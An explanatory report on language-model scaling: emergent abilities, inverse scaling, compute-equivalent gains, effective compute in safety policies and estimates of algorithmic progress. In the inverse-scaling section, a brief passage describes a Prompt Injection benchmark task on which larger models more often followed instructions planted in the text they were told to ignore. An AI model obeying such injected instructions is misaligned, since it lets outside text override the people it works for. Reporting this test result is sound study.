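This is the best evidence in the debate that a flat start is not always an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. But performance above the threshold climbed gradually, so it is evidence of a sharp start rather than a leap. The exact starting point is also uncertain, because luck typically moves a guessing model's score by 1.4 percentage points on a test of 1,000 four-option questions, which could hide a small real ability.

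The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not reach new thresholds.

### Progress before the jump

If a model is making hidden progress while its score is flat, a developer might be able to detect that progress. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in small transformers. They trained each transformer on one of ten tasks that can be solved by an exact method, such as adding binary numbers or finding the shortest path between two points in a network. They tuned the model size, batch size and learning rate for each compute budget and never repeated training examples.

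On six of the ten tasks, the loss barely improved or fell slowly over a wide range of compute and then dropped steeply. Because loss is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these drops. For one task, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, the loss dropped steeply with longer lists but not with lists of eight numbers.

Naidu and colleagues then checked whether the networks had learned the intermediate results that a standard method would calculate. One of these is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column's total is too large for one digit. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read the carry from the network's internal numbers. Before the loss dropped, a probe could read the carry better from trained networks than from random ones. They call such intermediate results "quiet features" because the network has learned them without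 its predictions improving much.

To test whether the features mattered, they erased each one from the network's internal numbers and measured the loss again. For comparison, they also erased random directions.

| Task and feature | Loss of intact network | Feature erased | Random direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-bit addition, next bit of the first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
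| 32-bit addition, next bit of the first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, points waiting for a visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Erasing a feature usually did much more damage than erasing a random direction, though in one case it had no effect. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because these tasks need every part of the method to work at once. A network that computes only some of the carries correctly still gets the answer wrong.

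The addition networks in the table had already mastered the task before the researchers erased any features. Erasing a feature therefore shows that the finished network uses it, but not that learning it earlier led to the drop. Many quiet features also became harder to detect after the drop, and the researchers did not find out why. The networks were tiny, at most 512 numbers wide, and each learned a single task. Michaud and colleagues' theory suggests that a general language model would have many such drops at different times, which add up to a smooth average.

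*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation of the model. This evidence also comes from small models, and a change in vocabulary is very different from a new ability to solve problems.

Developers could in principle use probes to tell that an ability is developing, but Naidu and colleagues knew which intermediate results to look for. Nobody knows this for most of the tasks people give to language models.

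Fine-tuning smaller models on the task is another way to look for a hidden ability. Wei and colleagues report several cases in which better training reduced the model size needed for an ability. Other researchers soon made instruction fine-tuning work in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, and OpenAI fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose outputs human raters preferred to those of much larger models. A developer could find the size at which fine-tuned models begin to succeed, then estimate how much larger a model must be to succeed without fine-tuning.

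To make that estimate, the developer has to know how far fine-tuning moves the threshold, which can be measured only on tasks where ordinary models already succeed. Fine-tuning may also teach a skill that pre-training would not have produced at any size. Van Adrichem and colleagues avoid this second problem by giving models hints, which don't change the model.

### Tasks that get worse with size

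Scores on some tasks fall as models grow. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which models do worse as their training loss falls. Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples and show the trend on GPT-3 models. The organisers then tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Entrants had no access to some of these models, so they could not choose examples that exploited the quirks of one series.

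The contest drew 99 entries, of which 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each. None met the criteria for the second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the tasks by four suspected causes.

| Suspected cause | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | Memo Trap | The prompt asks for a new ending to a famous quotation, and the model gives the familiar one |
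| The model imitates flaws in its training text | Modus Tollens | From "if P then Q" and "not Q", the model fails to conclude "not P" |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | NeQA | The model answers a question as if the word "not" were missing |
| Correct examples in the prompt are misleading | Hindsight Neglect | The model judges a bet by how it turned out instead of by its odds |

In another winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often. GPT-4 also wrongly corrected the spelling in one of the examples. Larger models have probably learned more firmly which spellings are likely, which makes them less likely to follow the instruction.

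All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these declines, because the winning entries measured performance by the loss on the correct answer. But loss can also rise when a model becomes more confident in the same wrong answers. Since entrants searched for failures on purpose, the contest can't show how common such tasks are.

Several of the declines reversed when Google researchers tested the larger PaLM models, so performance followed a U-shaped curve as scale increased. On NeQA, this could happen because models learn to answer the original questions before they learn to account for the "not" added to them. Each question has two options, so a small model that can do neither gets about 50%. A medium-sized model that could answer 80% of the original questions but ignores the "not" gets 20%. A larger model that takes the "not" into account could get 80%.

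According to Wei and colleagues, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods on TruthfulQA, but the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 percentage points above chance on a later multiple-choice version.

The opposite reversal happened on a task called Prompt Injection, in which the prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, and that text contains an instruction. Performance first improved with size and then got worse, so a developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to resist such instructions better.

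## Training compute as a unit for comparing improvements

Developers improve language models in many ways besides making them larger. They clean the training text, fine-tune a finished model on worked examples, connect it to a search engine, or have it write out its reasoning. Each technique helps on different benchmarks, so it is hard to tell which matter most. Researchers often compare them by estimating how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement. Kim and colleagues similarly expressed the benefit of weight decay as an amount of extra text.

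### Why scale is the baseline

Researchers know the effect of training compute better than the effect of almost anything else they can change. Kaplan and colleagues measured it over eight orders of magnitude, and the GPT-3 models extended the trend by two more. More training compute also tends to improve a model's average performance over many tasks, even if some scores stall or fall, whereas giving a model a calculator improves little besides arithmetic. Developers can also measure compute and buy more of it. If a new method improves a model as much as 1.5 times the compute would, they can compare the cost of the extra compute with the salaries of the people who would build the method.

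Another reason is that a gain in small models may disappear in large ones. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the better warmup and tuning mattered mostly at small compute budgets. By contrast, instruction fine-tuning initially helped only very large models. Developers can't see either pattern by testing at a single size, so they have to compare the scaling curves with and without the change.

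Suppose a new method lowers the loss by 3% at 10 million parameters, 2% at 100 million and 1% at a billion. If the trend continues, the method will not lower the loss at all at 10 billion. A method that lowers the loss by 1% at all three sizes is probably a better choice for a large model, even though it helps less at 10 million parameters.

Ganguli and colleagues list this test among five ways developers use scaling laws. If a change stops helping as models grow, the developer can move the people working on it to scaling. Developers also use the laws to estimate the lowest loss they can reach with a given budget, and to judge whether scale alone might produce an ability that small models lack. The laws also help with debugging, because when a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, something has probably gone wrong. Faults that get worse with size include rounding errors, bad data,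 overfitting and hardware problems.

The fifth use is to compare models of different sizes. Suppose a rival's model has 10% more parameters and a loss 2% lower. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, the extra parameters would lower the loss by only 0.7%, so the rest must come from something else, such as better data. If a better method lowers the loss as much as a 10% increase in size would, a developer can adopt the method or enlarge the model, whichever is cheaper.

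Small experiments are still useful. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. But the list includes only methods that developers kept, so it can't show how many other gains disappeared at scale.

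### Predictability and investment

Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. A developer spends a known amount for a fairly predictable return, whereas speculative research often has an open-ended cost and an uncertain result. This predictability makes a large training run easier to justify within a big institution.

Scaling laws predict the cost of reaching a given loss, but they predict the return only if something people will pay for improves smoothly as the loss falls. The film recommender met that condition, and the forecast was a reason not to build it. For products that improve less regularly, Ganguli and colleagues rely on averages. A search company can't tell which queries a better model will help with, but it earns money from all of them together. A scaling law gives much less reassurance to a company whose product depends on one task,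 since performance on most of the individual tasks in Lourie and colleagues' study was unpredictable.

The same predictability encourages developers to build models whose particular abilities nobody has foreseen. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a burst of models with between 100 billion and 530 billion parameters came from developers in several countries, including China, Israel and South Korea. Ganguli and colleagues take this as a sign of strong economic incentives, but they also name prestige as a motive, and the announcements are equally consistent with prestige.

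### Converting a gain into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call their unit the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. They use it for "post-training enhancements", which are techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, using the best split between model size and data, and measure its performance p on a benchmark.
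2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute that also has the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the CEG.

The calculation is easiest for loss. Suppose an improvement lowers the loss by 3%, and loss falls with compute as C^(−0.05). Then

(C′/C)^(−0.05) = 0.97, so CEG = 0.97^(−20) ≈ 1.8.

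A 3% reduction in loss is worth 1.8 times the training compute, but this figure depends heavily on the scaling law. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, loss cannot fall below 1.82 nats, so reducing total loss by 3% removes more than 3% of the reducible loss. That reduction is worth about 1.6 times the compute for a model with a loss of 3 nats, and about 14 times for Chinchilla, which has a loss of 1.97. The multiplier is larger for Chinchilla because extra compute reduces loss very little near the 1.82-nat limit.

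Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they usually had no curve relating benchmark scores to training compute. Instead, they searched published results for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower limit on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

Toolformer is their first example. It is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. They started from an existing model, GPT-J, which took 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 updates of 128 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, so it took about

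6 × 6 billion × 262 million ≈ 10¹⁹ operations,

or roughly 0.1% of the original training.

Toolformer did better than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning about dates. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, about 20 times as many as Toolformer, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on these tests is above 20. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model with 66 billion parameters, which gives a CEG above 7. Access to a translation system did not noticeably improve Toolformer's translation, so the CEG there is about 1. The benefit of the same fine-tuning therefore ranged from nothing to the equivalent of more than 20 times the training compute, depending on the task.

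### What the techniques of 2023 were worth

Davidson and colleagues covered five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5, and many had one above 20. The fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, but some techniques greatly increased the compute needed for every answer. The table gives a selection, with the compute for each relative to the same model without the enhancement.

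| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | about 13 on questions with long answers | 0.01% | same |
| Solved examples in the prompt | above 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought (writing out the reasoning) | above 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
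| Verification (choosing the best of 100 solutions) | above 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training the verifier on each step of a solution | about 8, compared with an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | same |
| An agent that tests and revises its code (LATS) | above 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on general science, above 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | same |
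| Fine-tuning on instructions and human ratings (InstructGPT) | above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on three other tests, none on many | 0.3% | same |

The last column matters because the CEG counts only training compute. In verification, a 6-billion-parameter model writes 100 solutions, and a second copy, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, rates each one. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer, even though the larger model took at least 26 times as much compute to train. But writing and rating the solutions takes 200 passes through the small model, which use about seven times as much compute as one pass through the large one. At 200 tokens per solution, this extra compute cancels the saving in training after roughly 700 million answers. Verification therefore saves compute when the goal is to show that a model can do something, but it may use more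 compute overall than the larger model when serving millions of users.

The highest figure in the table, for InstructGPT, is the least convincing. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human demonstrations of following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to favour answers that people preferred. Human raters judged the results. Fine-tuning improved the ratings by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning then improved them by more than a further 130-fold increase did. Multiplying the two gives 3,900. But reinforcement learning had trained the model to win exactly this kind of approval. On many ordinary language tests, InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3.

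These techniques were the state of the art in 2023, and newer ones may require more additional compute. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that training early reasoning models took up to 20% more compute than training the models they were based on. It used a curve fitted to models of different sizes to estimate a CEG of roughly 10 on mathematics and science benchmarks, with a range from 1 to 100.

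### How far to trust the unit

A technique with a CEG of 20 on arithmetic is less useful than 20 times the training compute, which would also improve the model's translation, coding and much else. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat the number as a rough guide to a technique's importance on one benchmark. They also expect diminishing returns when developers combine techniques for the same task, so multiplying the separate gains would usually overestimate the combined gain.

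Many of the figures also depend on which models existed. The CEG of 9 for chain of thought comes from PaLM, which Google trained with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. If chain of thought improves the 62-billion model by more than moving up to the 540-billion model would, its CEG is above 540/62, or about 9. Google trained no PaLM model between those two sizes or above the largest, so this comparison could not have shown a CEG of 4 or 30.

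The baseline can also be poorly trained. Google trained all three PaLM models on 780 billion tokens, which is about 13 tokens per parameter for the middle model but only 1.4 for the largest. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model could have reached the largest model's loss with about 60% of the compute. Against a well-trained baseline, the step from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters is therefore worth only about 5 times the compute, and the gain of 9 falls to about 5.

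Because of this problem, Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate from a study of models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, which were probably closer to the best split. On seven of the eight benchmarks, chain of thought helped only as much as a 1.2- to 2-fold increase in training compute. These benchmarks involve less mathematics than those in the first estimate, so the change in baseline only partly explains the lower gains.

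On the eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, but the estimate was 0.05, which would normally indicate great harm. The estimate was misleading because the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted line matched higher scores to less compute.

The opposite error is more common, because a flat baseline inflates the gain. Suppose a score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute. An enhancement that adds g points then has a CEG of

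10^(g/s).

On one question-answering benchmark, the LATS agent scored 71 and a simpler agent scored 32, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with an estimated ten times the compute, so the CEG is 10^(39/15), or about 400. If ten times the compute actually added 20 points, the CEG would be about 90, and if it added 10 points, the CEG would be about 8,000. The 15-point figure comes from only two models, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of either. The same kind of calculation gave a CEG of 1.2 million for fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text and then taking the most common of many answers, a figure that Davidson and colleagues themselves call implausible.

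A huge CEG can mean little, as on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A small model that could browse the web and choose the best of several answers gained more on this test than it would have from a 220-fold increase in training compute. But larger GPT-3 models did worse on the test than smaller ones, so almost any improvement would have beaten adding compute.

For some tasks, an improvement can't be expressed as an amount of training compute. GPT-4 could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals when connected to laboratory equipment. A model that can only produce text can't do this at any size, so no amount of training compute is equivalent to connecting the equipment. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing agent designs with each other instead, but they found little data for doing so.

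Selection could also inflate the estimated gains. Researchers who invent a technique choose the benchmarks, and they are more likely to compare it with a larger model if the comparison makes the technique look good. Davidson and colleagues then usually kept the highest gain they found on each benchmark. This makes sense if each gain is a lower limit, because the highest lower limit is the most informative, but it also favours comparisons in which the enhanced model scored well by chance.

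Finally, the gain can change with scale, and its size then depends on how it is defined. Suppose the loss falls as C^(−0.05) with the old method and as C^(−0.06) with a new one, and the two losses are equal at some small budget. At 10,000 times that budget, a developer who kept the old method would need 6.3 times the compute to match the new one, while a developer who switched could reach the old method's loss with 4.6 times less compute. Davidson and colleagues use the first measure, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the second and treats it as a function of compute.

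Controlled experiments can remove some of these problems, because researchers can train the same kind of model with and without a technique. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a test of this kind that measured the compute a scaled-down version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, needed to reach the same loss. But a result from a model of this size can't show whether the gain holds in much larger ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) therefore separates techniques that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute.

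A very large CEG can also correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there may not be enough text for it. The CEG would then describe only what the scaling curve predicts, since a developer could not get the same result by training a larger model.

### Effective compute in forecasts and safety policies

Forecasters use the same conversion to combine several sources of progress in one number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

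effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better methods.

If a developer doubles training compute and adopts methods that need a third as much compute to reach the same loss, effective compute grows sixfold. This assumes that the new methods shift the scaling curve without changing its slope, so that the same efficiency factor applies at every compute budget.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about how AI could speed up research, multiplies gains in this way. It estimates that the compute in notable training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold each year, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. It adds a further factor of 3 for post-training enhancements and concludes that progress is equivalent to increasing physical compute more than 30-fold a year.

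The three factors rest on very different evidence. The growth in compute is based on public records and estimates, though its 90% interval for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. The efficiency gain is harder to measure, and published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The post-training factor comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic. It is also the least suitable for multiplying with the others, because many post-training enhancements help only on certain tasks, while the other two factors are meant to describe progress in general.

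*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses past models to illustrate what growth in effective compute means in practice. It estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to a million between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or about ten million if post-training is included. GPT-2 could barely write coherent text, while GPT-4 could answer questions on a wide range of subjects. This gives a sense of what another increase of the same size might bring, but only if future increases in effective compute improve ability by similar amounts, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

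Anthropic has used effective compute to decide when to test its models for dangerous abilities. In October 2024, it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing severe risks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that under the new version the company would routinely check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since the last full assessment. If either was true, it would do another. The post objects that "routinely" is vague and that a firm commitment to a full assessment every six months would be better.

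The two triggers are closely matched, because effective compute quadruples in a little over six months at a growth rate of 13.5-fold a year. The compute trigger would therefore matter mainly when a developer progressed faster than the trend, for example through one unusually large training run. If post-training enhancements also count, a single technique with a CEG above 4 could activate the compute trigger without any new pre-training.

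The earlier version of the policy had separate sections on the preliminary check and the full assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, is built around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Rules for the timing of those reports have replaced the section on the preliminary check, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic has stopped tracking effective compute.

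A company can also schedule tests without this unit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. A schedule based only on stages or dates doesn't require an estimate of efficiency gains, but it doesn't account for how much a model has improved since its last test.

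Davidson and colleagues argue that evaluators should run these tests with the best enhancements available, since a test of the bare model would miss what users can add to it. They also argue that evaluators should treat the result as a lower limit, because someone may find a better technique after release. They therefore propose a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's 2023 policy created such a buffer by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks.

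The low cost of enhancements also creates a problem for rules that apply only to large training runs. The compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, which only a few organisations could afford. Fine-tuning with 0.1% of that compute would cost about $50,000, and with 0.01% about $5,000. A regulator who monitors only large chip purchases would see the original training run but miss a later enhancement that improves performance on a particular task as much as several times more training compute would.

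## How much of the progress came from better algorithms

To calculate effective compute, a forecaster has to know how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same loss. Forecasters usually start with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that better methods made pre-training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Later experiments on small models found less than a hundredth of that gain and suggest that much of the rest exists only at large scale.

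### Adding the calendar to a scaling law

Developers improved their methods and enlarged their models in the same years, so a simple comparison of old and new models mixes the two effects. To separate them, Ho and colleagues collected language model test results from about 200 papers, spanning 2012 to 2023. They could use about 231 models, all tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text.

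They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, which grow steadily with the year of publication, Y:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y₀ is a reference year. If two models have the same size and the same amount of text but the later one has a lower loss, the formula attributes the difference to better methods. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years.

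In the first version of the paper, the fitted constants are a = 0.06 and b = 0.90, so effective compute doubles every 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published version gives a doubling time of 6.1 months for the preferred formula and 7.5 months across all the formulas the team tried. Doubling every 7.5 months for nine years multiplies effective compute by 2^14.4, or about 22,000.

The total gain is very uncertain, because small changes in the doubling time compound over nine years. The preferred formula's 90% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.3 to 11.3 months, which gives total gains of about 7 billion times and 750 times. Ho and colleagues also note that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. The separate values of a and b mean little, since neither differs clearly from zero on its own. The formula also counts cleaner training text as a better method.

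As a check, the team looked for later models that matched a well-known one with less compute. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for models that matched GPT-2, 6.9 for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports an even wider spread of halving times for image classifiers, from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%. There may therefore be no single rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues let the exponents change over time, the formula fitted almost as well, so their data can't show whether better methods lowered the scaling curve or made it steeper.

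Better methods contributed less than scale, even with a 22,000-fold gain. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which accounts for a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Scale accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement in a second calculation, which averages each factor's contribution to the fall in loss.

### When better methods and larger datasets go together

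The formula assumes that everyone who publishes in the same year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the most text also have the best methods, the fit attributes the benefits of both to the text and underestimates progress. If developers with better methods can compete using less text, the fit underestimates the value of text and overestimates progress.

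Whitfill simulated the problem with the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues used, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The fit estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much he assumed methods differ between developers.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. Their fit gives an exponent for data of 0.04, while experiments that keep the method fixed give about 0.37. The rate of progress is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the fit overstates the yearly rate about ninefold. That rate is on a logarithmic scale, so dividing it by nine would cut the total from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

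That correction is probably too large. Ho and colleagues think their exponent is low because most of the models in their data used amounts of compute at which the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves have similar slopes. Whitfill also acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. He recommends experiments in which researchers choose the method and the compute independently.

### Removing the improvements one at a time

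In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside the network) before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
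| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedule | under 1.05 |

Together, the improvements saved less compute than multiplying their separate gains would predict. By that calculation, a transformer with older versions of four components (normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule) should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Using individual training curves instead of fitted ones changes the measured gains to 2.7 and 5.9 times respectively,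 both still below the predictions.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a network suit one another, so putting an old component into a modern network raises the loss by more than the component's age alone would explain. For instance, AdamW's predecessor Adam helps transformers, while most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

Some changes are hard to test in such small networks, so the team took values for them from other studies: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

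### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing gain might appear only in larger models. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. With the irreducible loss fixed at 1.9 nats, the lowest losses followed

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

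Transformer with older components: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

The transformers' curves are steeper than the LSTM's, so their advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and added the other changes. Because the gains multiply, the last column shows each change's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

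| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan and colleagues' split | 352 | 72% |
| From that split to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain is about the same at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes whose value depends on scale therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. The real gap is probably larger, because the reconstruction covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, while their extrapolation covers nine. At a doubling time of 7.5 months, eleven years would give about 200,000.

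The reconstruction also depends on a very long extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in the experiment took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, though the two changes would still account for most of it.

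The LSTM's curve might be steeper with better tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time doing the same for LSTMs. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, 7.9% of combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Because this share varied with model size, a limited search can distort a curve's slope as well as its height. Hestness and colleagues had also found nearly equal exponents for two different designs, but neither was a transformer.

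### What the Chinchilla split was worth

Replacing Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute between model size and training data with the Chinchilla split changed neither the network nor the optimiser. But its benefit also grows with compute, because the two splits differ more at larger budgets. In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the newer split reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models of GPT-2's scale and 4 for models of PaLM's.

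Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute saving. They assumed the published Chinchilla formula is correct, calculated the loss of a model that follows the older rule, and then calculated how much compute the Chinchilla split would need to reach the same loss. The saving is a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations and about 11 at GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³.

But developers did not follow the older rule strictly, so the change of rule probably saved them less than the formula suggests. Under the older rule, a model with GPT-3's compute budget should have about 510 billion parameters and be trained on 100 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. For the model OpenAI trained, the saving is a factor of about 3 with the published constants and only 1.6 with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

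### One invention, many rates of progress

A single multiplier can't describe a gain that depends on scale, so Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

Suppose that the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.10) with an old method and as C^(−0.15) with a new one, and that both give the same loss at a budget of 1 unit. The new method then needs C^(2/3) units to match the old one at C units, so f(C) = C^(1/3). Suppose also that the budget grows fourfold every year.

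| Year | Budget | Gain relative to the old method | Gain relative to the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 16 | 1 |
| 9 | 262,144 | 64 | 1 |

Suppose nobody invents anything after year 0. A researcher who compares each year's models with the new method finds no growth in efficiency. One who compares them with the old method still finds that efficiency grows by 59% a year, but this growth comes from larger budgets.

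The estimated rate of progress also depends on the baseline for real designs. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, mixture-of-experts transformers gain about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and nothing relative to ordinary transformers. The second figure follows because they assumed, without testing it, that mixture-of-experts designs are worth a factor of 2 at every scale.

The gain also depends on which method has the 2023 budget. For the LSTM and the older transformer, the published curves give a gain of about 1,400-fold if the transformer has that budget and about 230-fold if the LSTM has it. The reconstructed total of 3,360-fold matches the first case.

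### Do newer designs keep their advantage?

Mixture-of-experts networks use only some of their parameters for each token. Among the studies that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed, a comparison on images found that this reduced training compute by a factor of slightly less than 2, and a study that compared networks at equal training compute suggests a considerably smaller gain. Another study reports larger gains but did not match compute. These studies do not establish how the gain changes with scale, but it could grow, because developers have found better ways to increase the number of experts as models get larger.

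One experiment compared optimisers directly, though on small models. The curves for transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD were nearly parallel, so AdamW's advantage, a factor of 1.67, barely changed over the range tested. Those runs used batches of about 8,000 tokens (64 short passages). SGD training was less stable, and the researchers found it almost impossible to scale with batches larger than 128 passages. OpenAI trained the largest GPT-3 model with batches of 3.2 million tokens, so AdamW may matter more to a large developer than the factor of 1.67 suggests.

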